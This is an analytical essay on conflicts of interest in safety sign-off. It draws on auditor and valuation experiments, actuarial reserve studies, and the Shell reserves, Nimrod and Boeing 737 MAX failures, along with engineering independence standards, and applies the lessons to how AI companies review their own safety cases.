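*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) first describes an experiment with 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others.

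The effect is modest, but the manipulation was weak, since nobody paid the auditors for their answers or asked them to defend those answers to a client. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Some had to work out the right accounting before they saw the company's version, but this did not detectably reduce the bias, so forming their own view first may not protect reviewers.

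The other two experiments tested whether paying people for accuracy would remove the bias. The participants, who were students and members of the public, acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a fictional company, not as auditors. Each agent first advised a client on the price, then privately estimated what the company was really worth. Agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million valuation given by a panel of eight professors.

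| Average private estimate | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment that varied how agents earned their fee | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $13.7 million |
| Experiment that varied how well agents knew their client | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $13.9 million |

The agents had no reason to skew these private estimates, and a small reason not to, but their estimates still favoured their clients. Whether an agent received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or the hope of future work made no reliable difference. Chatting with clients, rather than never meeting them, also made no reliable difference, though each group was small enough that the experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

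Agents also underestimated how biased they were. In the first of these two experiments, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the second, 57% of agents bet they were within $1.5 million of the professors, and only 25% were right. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the general process "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

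Every agent could earn the payment for accuracy, so these experiments show that the payment didn't remove the bias, but not whether it reduced the bias. The payment was also small, at three dollars. A safety reviewer has more to lose from a mistake, and more time to think, than a student valuing a fictional company. But she may also have spent years at the AI company, and her shares in it could be worth far more than an agent's $9 fee.

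The results from Gujarat, where paying auditors for accuracy seemed to help, are consistent with these findings. A pollution auditor who wants to be more accurate can take the sample and report what the instrument shows. Someone valuing a company has no such instrument and has to correct for a bias whose size she misjudges. Much of the work in a safety case is more like valuing a company, particularly judging that the remaining risk is low enough.

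The midpoints in the table suggest a better remedy. Each group of agents was off by several million dollars, but the average of the two sides was within $0.3 million of the professors' figure in both experiments. This was partly luck, since opposite biases won't always be the same size. The result still supports procedures like the written dissent that OpenAI proposed for training runs, which can help even if the dissenter isn't neutral. However, the agents in the experiments worked for clients with opposite interests, while OpenAI's dissenter and training team work for the same company. The dissenter's bias towards caution is therefore probably weaker than the team's bias towards going ahead.

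### Signing at the top of the form

Even if pay doesn't make people unbiased, signing a declaration might make them more careful. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) claimed that people reported more honestly if they signed a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and from 13,488 car insurance customers who reported their mileage. Governments around the world tried to apply the finding, which would have been a cheap way to reduce cheating.

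Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six studies with 5,794 people in total and found no effect from signing first. One of the studies repeated the 2012 paper's first experiment with 1,235 people. They also found that the two groups in the insurance data differed before the study began. Customers who later signed at the bottom had driven about 75,000 miles on average, and those who signed at the top about 60,000. Random assignment of so many people should have produced nearly equal averages. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to a note by one of its authors on Many Co-Authors' *Living #100* (2023).

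These studies compare signing first with signing last, and provide much less evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues mention two comparisons, one from each paper, in which people who signed at the bottom were no more honest than people who didn't sign, but consider this too little evidence for a conclusion. Some laboratory studies of honesty pledges have found less cheating among people who made them. An AI company therefore can't assume that a declaration above the signature line will make its safety reports more truthful. The signature may still be useful because it identifies who must answer for a false statement.

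In this episode, too, people were checking their own work. Five of the 2020 paper's seven authors had written the original, including Max Bazerman, who also co-wrote the experiments on buyers' and sellers' agents. The original authors had always trusted their data and left the problem uncorrected for eight years, during which other papers cited the result 345 times. But when new experiments by Bazerman and two colleagues who had not worked on the original failed, the three kept investigating, and the other original authors then joined them in publishing the new findings. The original authors' insider knowledge helped in the end, after new data had contradicted them.

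### Employed and outside actuaries

American insurance records provide some evidence of how employees perform over years in a real job, which laboratory studies can't show. Insurers may have their reserves certified by an actuary on staff or by an outside one, and must later publish how their estimates changed. In-house actuaries certified about 60% of American property and casualty reserves between 1999 and 2010.

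Weiss, Cheng and Lin (2024) compared the two groups over that period in *In-House Provision of Corporate Services*. They measured the error in a reserve as the original estimate minus the estimate five years later, divided by the insurer's assets. For example, if an insurer with $1 billion in assets expected $400 million in claims, and five years later expected $440 million for the same claims, its error would be −4%. A negative error means the insurer set aside too little and looked healthier than it was.

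Insurers with in-house actuaries set aside less money relative to what they turned out to need than insurers with outside actuaries did. The shortfall was larger at financially weak insurers, which have the most to gain from a low estimate. The difference appeared despite an American accounting standard that should have narrowed it by requiring an extra outside review when an employee certifies the reserves.

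After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American rules on financial reporting in 2002, weak publicly traded insurers became more cautious if they used outside actuaries. Those with in-house actuaries showed no significant change.

Using an outside actuary might not have fixed the reserves. Insurers choose who certifies their reserves, and a chief executive who wants a low figure may prefer an employee she can influence. Her preference would then explain both the in-house actuary and the low reserve. An insurer with unusually complicated policies might also need an actuary on staff who understands them, and its reserves would have larger errors no matter who certified them.

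Weiss and colleagues tried to address this by matching each insurer that used an in-house actuary with a similar one that used an outsider. Matching accounts for differences that appear in the data, such as size or type of business, but not for a chief executive's private wish for a low figure.

An in-house actuary's lower reserve figure could be more accurate for a healthy insurer that would otherwise set aside too much. *In-House Provision of Corporate Services* reports yearly averages for 1999 to 2002 that show weak insurers falling short by 7% to 9% of their assets, while healthy ones set aside around 3% too much. These averages combine both kinds of actuary.

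Canadian records are more favourable to employees. *Loss Reserves and the Employment Status of the Appointed Actuary* (Kelly, Kleffner and Li, 2012) studied insurers there from 1995 to 2010 and found no systematic difference between employed actuaries and consultants in the size or direction of their errors. Both groups produced relatively unbiased estimates, and the paper concluded that an actuary's employment status did not compromise objectivity.

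Less reassuringly, the employed actuaries' errors varied with the insurance market cycle, in which prices alternate between high and low, while the consultants' errors did not. Employees could therefore be unbiased on average but more affected by business conditions at the times when a reader most needs an accurate figure.

It isn't clear why the two countries' results differ, because the studies used different methods and definitions of error, and the countries have different institutions. If the American result reflects a real effect of employment, the Canadian one suggests that a profession and its regulator can prevent it. AI safety reviewers have no comparable profession with entry requirements and a shared method, so the Canadian result is probably harder to reproduce at an AI company than the American one.

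Employees also differ in how closely they are tied to management. Kamiya and Milidonis (2018), in *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion*, studied only American insurers with in-house actuaries, from 2007 to 2014, and compared actuaries who were also company officers with those who were not. Officers help run the company, and bonuses tend to make up more of their pay. They under-reserved more often than the other actuaries, and the difference was associated with incentives to reduce taxes and manage reported earnings.

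Both groups set aside too much on average, and the officers' average error was about half the others' (1.02 against 2.19 on the study's scale). But the officers had fewer estimates with no error, so their average was smaller partly because shortfalls cancelled out surpluses. An average error near zero is therefore not enough to show that a checker is accurate.

A biased insider can still be more accurate than an outsider with no average bias. Suppose an insider's two estimates are 2% and 4% too low, and an outsider's are 10% too low and 10% too high. The outsider's errors average out to zero, but both of the insider's estimates are closer to the truth. A reader who knew that the insider's estimates averaged 3% too low could add 3% and get within about 1% each time.

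Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit rating agencies that suggest the same lesson about incentives. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, although both worked for the same company. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, which suggests that an outside firm can lean towards its clients.

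### When nobody can take a second reading

Some statements in a safety case could be rechecked almost as easily as a pollution reading. An AI company's report on a new model may contain dozens of test scores, and an outsider with access to the model could rerun a random sample. If 29% of the scores were false, as in Gujarat under the old system, rechecking ten would expose at least one false score 97% of the time (1 − 0.71¹⁰). If only 5% were false, ten rechecks would expose one about 40% of the time. A few rechecks are therefore enough to detect a very unreliable system but not to certify a good one.

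A second test of an AI model is harder to interpret than one in Gujarat, where the colleges measured the same pollutant at the same outlet by the same method. Two teams that test a model for hacking skill may use different prompts and tools, and the more patient team will usually get a higher score. If the second team scores higher, the first may have been dishonest, lazy or just less skilled. Checkers would have to agree on the version of the model, the tools and the amount of effort before anyone could judge them fairly.

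Random assignment is also harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, where more than 30 audit firms took part each year and a plant could receive any of several. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. This would suit AI, as long as the company could not end the assignment early.

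Outsiders could look for one sign of shading by checking whether several companies' published estimates for new models repeatedly land just below the level that would require stronger safeguards. Honest measurements sometimes land there too, and a single case, such as Anthropic's estimate of just under two for its research speed-up, proves nothing. A developer may also deliberately stop just short of a threshold, as a factory may clean its wastewater only enough to meet the limit. Repeat measurements ruled out that explanation in Gujarat. Without such checks, a cluster of near misses would mostly show people where to recheck first.

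No such recheck exists for the claim that a model has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Later events reveal insurers' errors, but they may never reveal an error in this claim. An AI company could partly make up for this by asking its reviewers to forecast smaller events, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within 90 days of release. If reviewers gave each of 40 such events a 5% chance, about two should happen. If ten did, the company would know that its reviewers were too optimistic about ordinary failures and have good reason to doubt their estimates of rare ones. A good score would be less informative, because someone can forecast ordinary failures well and still misjudge a kind of disaster that has never happened.

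Gujarat's reform also did little about plants that filed no report. In each year of the experiment, roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit, and the researchers found signs that, under the old system, these included particularly dirty plants. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them. The regulator could punish a plant that refused to file by closing it and cutting off its water and electricity, whereas the American AI companies' pledge to work with outside evaluators is voluntary.

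## Failed sign-off at Shell, on the Nimrod aircraft and at Boeing

Official inquiries can show how a false statement got past everyone who should have stopped it, because investigators read the emails and question the people who signed. Experiments rarely show this, though they can measure how far checkers favour the people they check. At Shell the checker was a retired employee. On the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, it was a separate company. At Boeing, the manufacturer's own staff did the checking on behalf of the regulator.

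### Shell's part-time auditor

Oil companies listed in the United States must report to investors their "proved" reserves, meaning the oil and gas they are reasonably certain to recover under existing prices and conditions. Investors also watch the reserve replacement ratio, which compares the reserves a company adds with the amount it pumps. A company with a ratio below 100% is using up its reserves faster than it replaces them.

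In early 2004 Shell admitted that 4.47 billion barrels, or about 23% of the reserves it had reported as proved for the end of 2002, did not meet the definition of proved reserves. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004), the correction cut Shell's reserves replacement ratio for 1998 to 2002 from 100% to about 80%. Shell settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

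Engineers and managers in each country's operating unit estimated its reserves. An internal Group Reserves Auditor then reported on whether the worldwide total was reasonable, and Shell included that total in its annual filing. The auditor was a retired Shell petroleum engineer who worked part-time and had no staff. He visited a handful of units a year, so each went four years or more between visits. He knew reservoirs well but had little or no training in auditing them or in the SEC's rules. He reported to the managers of exploration and production, whose figures he was checking, and he could not make anyone change a number. Between January 1999 and September 2003, he did not rate any unit "unsatisfactory".

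Shell's audit committee hired the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell to investigate, and the company published a summary of the findings in *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004). The auditor recalled that when he pointed out conflicts with SEC rules in his early years, the operating units replied that only Shell's own guidelines bound them. He thought he should have pushed harder, but that he would probably have lost his job if he had.

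He also helped keep doubtful reserves on the books. The SEC found that he sometimes let a booking stand because he was more optimistic about a project than the local managers were. At other times he advised managers to submit development plans they would probably never carry out, purely to support a booking.

A better-funded auditor might still have approved much of the total, because Shell's guidelines were looser than the law. In 1997, after several years of replacing less of its reserves than its competitors did, Shell set up a team to examine whether it was being too conservative. The next year it changed its guidelines so that proved reserves in older fields would rise to the most likely estimate. That estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the SEC's staff said a proved figure should be much more likely to go up later than down. The change added more than 1.2 billion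 barrels over four years. Shell told the public about it in one sentence, which said it had "refined" its estimation methods.

An AI company's reviewers face a similar difficulty when they check a model against a framework that the company wrote and can amend. They can apply the framework faithfully and still approve an unsafe model if it sets the wrong standard.

Several people at Shell saw the problem. In a January 2000 presentation, staff warned exploration managers that more than 600 million barrels of reserves in Nigeria depended on production forecasts that appeared to have been worked out backwards from the reserve figures. The managers stopped adding reserves there but removed none. The same presentation put the reserve replacement ratio for 1999 at 37%. Managers rejected that figure and reported 56%. The corrections of 2004 lowered the ratio to −5%, which showed that the staff's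 estimate had also been far too high.

Despite his poor resources, the auditor found the problem in Nigeria and repeated the warning about it in three annual reports, but he had no power to do anything about it. In January 2002 he also wrote that Shell's rules for booking new fields were sometimes too lenient. The following month, Shell's most senior managers received a note saying that about 2.3 billion barrels might be at risk, around half of what the company later had to remove, but it did not recommend removing any of them.

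According to Davis Polk's summary, the managers played for time, hoping that new discoveries or extended licences would justify the old bookings. In May 2002 the chairman, Philip Watts, urged Walter van de Vijver, the head of exploration and production, to leave "no stone unturned" in getting that year's ratio above 100%. In November 2003 van de Vijver wrote to Watts that he was "sick and tired about lying" about the reserves.

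These objections reached the chairman but not the outside directors. Van de Vijver said that an unspoken rule kept executives from going directly to board members or the audit committee. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he had told a colleague to destroy a memo concluding that Shell might have to disclose the error immediately, though in-house lawyers made sure a copy survived.

But the directors did lack important information even when they asked for it. The audit committee requested a briefing on reserves, but when it got one in October 2003, nobody mentioned that the auditor had just rated Nigeria unsatisfactory. Staff had told the committee that gas which Shell burned on site, and had never counted, would offset much of the possible overstatement. By the October meeting they had cut their estimate of that offset from about 1 billion barrels to 300 million, but they didn't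 tell the committee.

Shell eventually exposed the error itself. Detailed studies of Nigeria and Oman in 2003 showed gaps too large to explain away, and outside lawyers advised on the duty to disclose. The company announced the first cut, of 3.9 billion barrels, on 9 January 2004, before any government agency had become involved. It then hired an engineering firm, Ryder Scott, to help recheck about 90% of its reserves, and announced further cuts in March and April. Insiders knew enough to find the mistake, but the company didn't tell investors until nearly two years after the note to senior managers.

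Shell's new head of exploration, Malcolm Brinded, said the company expected to book nearly all the barrels as proved eventually, about 85% of them within ten years. If he was right, Shell's geology was mostly sound but it had overstated its certainty, which was still a serious error because "proved" is a claim about certainty.

Watts and van de Vijver lost their posts, and Shell agreed to pay a $120 million penalty. The company moved the reserves auditor from the exploration business to its internal audit department, which has direct access to the audit committee. It added staff and outside experts, and promised to audit every major operating unit each year. The most senior managers now had to approve the reserves collectively. Davis Polk also recommended removing reserves from the scorecards that affected managers' pay. The amounts of pay involved might have been small, but staff believed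 the scorecards influenced behaviour.

### The Nimrod's independent adviser

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when overflowing fuel reached a very hot air pipe. The crew could not get to that part of the fuselage, which had no automatic system for putting out fires.

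The Nimrod had a safety case, which Britain's Ministry of Defence had required for military aircraft since 2002. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

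Three organisations produced and approved the document. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases, a project team at the ministry completed the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE's predecessors had introduced the design flaws when they fitted the hot pipes and the refuelling system between 1969 and 1989, so BAE was assessing its own company's earlier work and an independent adviser was a sensible precaution.

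BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, which destroyed XV230, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly.

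QinetiQ could have caught this by reading BAE's reports. It sent a badly briefed employee to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later endorsed the work without reading any of the reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* says the review blamed two QinetiQ employees. One had signed or approved the signing of reports he hadn't read, and the other was ultimately responsible for ensuring that QinetiQ signed nothing inappropriate. A second signature from the same firm added no assurance because neither man had checked the work.

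QinetiQ had not designed the aircraft or written the safety case. Haddon-Cave attributes its failure to a lax and compliant approach and to not clarifying its own role. A declaration of financial interests would not have revealed either problem. A separate organisation is useful only if someone in it reviews the evidence. The simplest check here would have been to ask QinetiQ which reports it had read and what it had found in them.

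The ministry's team gave the project to a fairly junior person with too little supervision and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later classified H73, one of the hazards BAE had left open, as "tolerable". This happened during years of upheaval, when the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the review, argues that the ageing fleet needed more care and vigilance just as the ministry was weakening its system for keeping aircraft safe.

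Almost everyone involved also assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for 30 years. That record was some evidence about common faults, but much weaker evidence about a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe, particularly once the RAF was flying the aircraft harder and refuelling it in the air. An AI company that points to months of uneventful use is making a similar argument, which gets weaker if users have since given the model new tools or more freedom.

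There had been more specific warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1998 a report warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the fleet's safety. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave says should have been a "wake up call".

The operators at the Nimrods' home base, who knew the aircraft best, had no chance to raise any of this in the safety case. None of them had helped to write it and very few even knew it existed, Haddon-Cave said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers. The ministry's contractors handed it over, and officials signed it off, during a slide presentation. He also complained that audits of safety cases tend to examine the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector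 had made the same complaint several years earlier to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

Only the crash exposed the error. An RAF board of inquiry worked out the probable cause in seven months, although most of the wreckage had disappeared, and Haddon-Cave then examined how the safety case had missed it. Haddon-Cave was not perfectly independent himself. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that the review was based in ministry premises, used some ministry staff and had no statutory powers, but considers that its conclusions and its naming of individuals leave no doubt about its independence.

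After an outside contractor and an outside adviser failed, Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator and the armed services to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted the documents to be short and renamed "risk cases", so that authors would stop assuming safety. He paired this with an independent airworthiness authority, so that the people with the most knowledge would write the argument but be regulated by somebody outside the chain of command.

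The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) by the Military Aviation Authority, which began work in April 2010. The government refused to rename safety cases, but the authority's manual for writing them, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

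In delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's employees approve work on the regulator's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses this arrangement widely. Boeing pays its engineers who have delegated authority, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they decide whether a part or a test complies with the rules. Around the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

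The FAA argues that it has to delegate because it could not do the work alone. Manufacturers employ specialists in flight software or new materials whom a government agency would struggle to recruit, and those specialists have seen the design develop. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in March 2019 that taking over all certification work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The system also had a good record, since American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the MAX crashes.

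Boeing and the FAA approved the MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It acted on the reading of a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air. A false reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. According to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and regarded the outcome as catastrophic. Some employees with delegated authority knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Authority is delegated to such employees because they have this kind of knowledge,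 but the regulator did not benefit from it.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in February 2021 that the FAA had relied on an incomplete description of MCAS when it decided how much of the review to delegate. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system and had made it considerably more powerful during development, and FAA engineers did not fully understand it until after the first crash. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them.

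Boeing had strong commercial reasons to hurry. Airbus was already selling a competing aircraft with more efficient engines, and Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch their pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

In 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees with delegated authority, and 39% of those who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Some 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey didn't measure how many of them approved something they should have refused, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer. But it gave Boeing a clear warning about its sign-off process two years before the first crash.

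FAA staff also faced pressure, even though they worked outside Boeing. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's engineers after Boeing objected to their findings. After the Lion Air crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

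Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects and give them advisers inside the agency. Managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. These changes mostly strengthen the employees' ties to the regulator and weaken their managers' power over them, but the manufacturer still pays them.

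In February 2024, an expert panel required by law found that Boeing had reorganised the unit, which left managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. However, managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first. The panel also found that many employees were unsure how Boeing's various channels for reporting safety concerns worked.

The FAA has cautiously returned some powers to Boeing. After the second crash it took back the right to issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787. In 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its general authority to approve work, and from the end of September it let Boeing issue some of those certificates again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. Alternating also lets the agency compare what the two sets of inspectors find on similar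 aircraft.

### What the three cases have in common

| Cause | Shell | Nimrod | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak data | Production forecasts that staff fitted to the reserves | Many hazards left open or unclassified | A slow pilot response that staff did not report to the FAA |
| Weak argument | Guidelines looser than the SEC's rules | An assumption that 30 years of flying proved safety | An assumption that pilots would react in about four seconds |
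| Pressure | Targets for replacing reserves | A 20% cost cut in five years | Competition with Airbus and the promise to Southwest |
| Lack of time | One part-time auditor for the whole world | Rushed work at BAE and unread reports | About 45 FAA staff for 1,500 Boeing employees |
| No route for dissent | An unspoken rule against going to directors | Crews who did not know about the safety case | Fear of the consequences of reporting pressure |

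In each case somebody inside had a crucial fact before the public learned of it. Shell's managers knew that billions of barrels were doubtful, BAE knew which hazards it had left open, and people at Boeing knew about the ten-second test. A duty to pass such facts to someone with the power to act on them would have helped more than better expertise among the signers. Shell's auditor reported what he knew about Nigeria for years, but the managers he told preferred to wait.

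Inquiries rarely cover approvals that went well, so even a cause found in all three cases may not be a useful warning sign. Suppose ten of a regulator's 1,000 approvals went wrong, and inquiries find that the signers were under pressure in nine of those ten. If half of the 990 good approvals also involved pressure, the failure rate was 1.8% with pressure (9 ÷ 504) and 0.2% without it (1 ÷ 496), so pressure would be an important warning sign. But if 90% of the good approvals involved pressure, the failure rate was 1% with or without it, and pressure would not help predict failure. An inquiry into only the ten failures would have the same findings in both situations.

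Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Investigators who know that H73 caused the fire can pick it out of a long list of hazards, but the people who signed in 2004 had to notice it among all the others. The inquiries were also incomplete. Davis Polk, for example, had less than two months, interviewed more than 90 people without putting them under oath, and left many documents unread.

Boeing's 2016 survey is free of hindsight because employees answered it before the MAX crashes. Its main weakness is that it covers only one company, and its 39% figure is hard to interpret without the same survey from a manufacturer whose approvals proved sound.

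## What written rules in other fields require of a signer

Shell's reserves auditor reported to the managers whose figures he was checking. Rules in engineering, oil, insurance and finance are meant to prevent this by defining independence through conditions an outsider can check, such as who the checker reports to, who can dismiss her and which data she must test. Few of these rules bar employees from signing. Most specify when an employee's signature is enough and what a reader should receive with it.

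### How engineers grade independence

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Someone must assess whether a system meets its level, and at higher levels the assessor must be more independent of the people who built it.

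According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, an independent person may assess a SIL 1 or SIL 2 system, though an independent department is preferable at SIL 2. SIL 3 requires at least an independent department, and preferably a separate organisation, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many companies discover gaps in independence late, when their assessors may already work inside the project team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has a reason to stress this problem.

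A "separate organisation" may be part of the same company. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the grades for American mines and allowed a third party to be a division or subsidiary of the same company if it had separate management and resources. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces similar guidance from the IEC. A large company with a skilled and separately managed unit may use it as the independent organisation, while a small company may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. An AI company could therefore meet the highest grade with a subsidiary whose staff all own shares in the parent.

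ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles (ISO, 2018), grades independence more finely. Carmakers rate each hazard from ASIL A to ASIL D, where D is the most serious, and the rating determines how independent each reviewer must be. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software and other systems, separates three kinds of independence.

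| Standard | Grade or kind | Who may check | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Independent person | Someone with no direct responsibility for the work | SIL 1, and the minimum at SIL 2 |
| IEC 61508 | Independent department | A department that did not do the work | Preferable at SIL 2, and the minimum at SIL 3 |
| IEC 61508 | Independent organisation | A body with separate management and resources | Preferable at SIL 3, and required at SIL 4 |
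| ISO 26262 | I0 | Someone other than the author, though the check is only a recommendation | Review of the test strategy at ASIL A |
| ISO 26262 | I1 | Someone other than the author | Review of the safety case at ASIL A and B |
| ISO 26262 | I2 | Someone with a different direct superior | Review of the safety case at ASIL C |
| ISO 26262 | I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority | Review of the safety case at ASIL D |
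| IEEE 1012 | Technical | People who did not work on the development | Full independence needs all three kinds |
| IEEE 1012 | Managerial | An organisation separate from the one that manages the development | As above |
| IEEE 1012 | Financial | Checkers whose budget the developers do not control | As above |

ISO 26262 requires I3 at every level for reviews of the impact analysis, which establishes whether a product is new or modified, and of the hazard analysis, which identifies what could go wrong and sets the ASIL. I3 applies even if the hazard analysis assigns no ASIL to any hazard, probably because a lenient rating would also reduce the independence required of every later review. AI companies make a similar classification when they decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, since the answer determines which safeguards they need. By the same logic, a company would use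 its most independent reviewer for that decision, especially when it concludes that the model is below the threshold.

ISO also requires that reviewers have access to the relevant information and tools, and support from the people who did the safety work. The person who assesses the whole product decides how deeply to look and what information the company must provide. Anthropic, by contrast, could deny some of METR's requests for data. The reviewers' report must identify the version of each document they read. If the product changes afterwards, the company has to repeat or supplement the relevant checks.

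Managerial independence under IEEE 1012 includes the checkers' control over their findings. *Why IV&V Matters* describes the rules for government computer projects, under which checkers must be able to send their results to state and federal managers without the developers reviewing or approving them first. Publication review at AI companies can give the developer that control instead, because the company may read an outside report before the public does and may be able to cut parts of it.

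Financial independence matters because developers who control the checkers' budget can reduce checking without interfering with any findings. The National Academies warn that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut checking when large software changes call for more of it. JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook, asks for all three kinds of independence "both in reality and perceptions".

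The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 also describes weaker arrangements. In the weakest, called "embedded", the developer's own employees work beside the development team and mostly check that the team follows its procedures. The embedded evaluators now working at AI companies are very different, because they come from outside.

Even strict organisational independence doesn't make people's mistakes independent. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The paper describes a similar danger in AI-written software, because an AI system that checks the work may share the weaknesses of the one that produced it. A safety department that used the company's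 own model to review test logs could have this problem even if its management were entirely separate.

### When an oil company's own engineer may sign

The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) published its standard for estimating and auditing oil reserves in 1977. According to Harrell's *SPE Estimating and Auditing Standards*, it covers terms, minimum qualifications, independence, objectivity and confidentiality. Harrell works for Ryder Scott, the firm that helped Shell recheck its reserves. The standard requires an auditor to have at least ten years' experience, including five in estimating reserves.

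The standard requires outside auditors to be independent, so they can't own shares in the client, lend it money, sit on its board or take a fee that depends on the result. Employed auditors can't meet these conditions, so the standard calls for objectivity instead. They should belong to a group that answers to senior management or the board and is separate from operating and investment decisions, and they should be free to report irregularities to the top executives or the directors.

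Shell's arrangement fell well short of this standard, but SPE's *Estimating and Auditing Standards for Reserves* (2001) describes the standard as voluntary, so Shell could ignore it without breaking any law.

American law relies mostly on disclosure. Since the end of 2009, Item 1202 of the SEC's Regulation S-K has required oil companies to describe their internal controls over reserve estimates and the qualifications of the technical person mainly responsible for them. Companies don't have to hire an outsider, but a company that says an outsider prepared or audited its estimates must file a report from that outsider. The report must include the methods, the data and the share of the reserves covered, so investors can see how much the outsider examined.

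Canada's rule, National Instrument 51-101, is stricter. An oil company that sells securities to the public must normally appoint an independent, qualified evaluator or auditor who reports to its board. This person must evaluate or audit at least 75% of the value of the company's proved and probable reserves, and review the rest.

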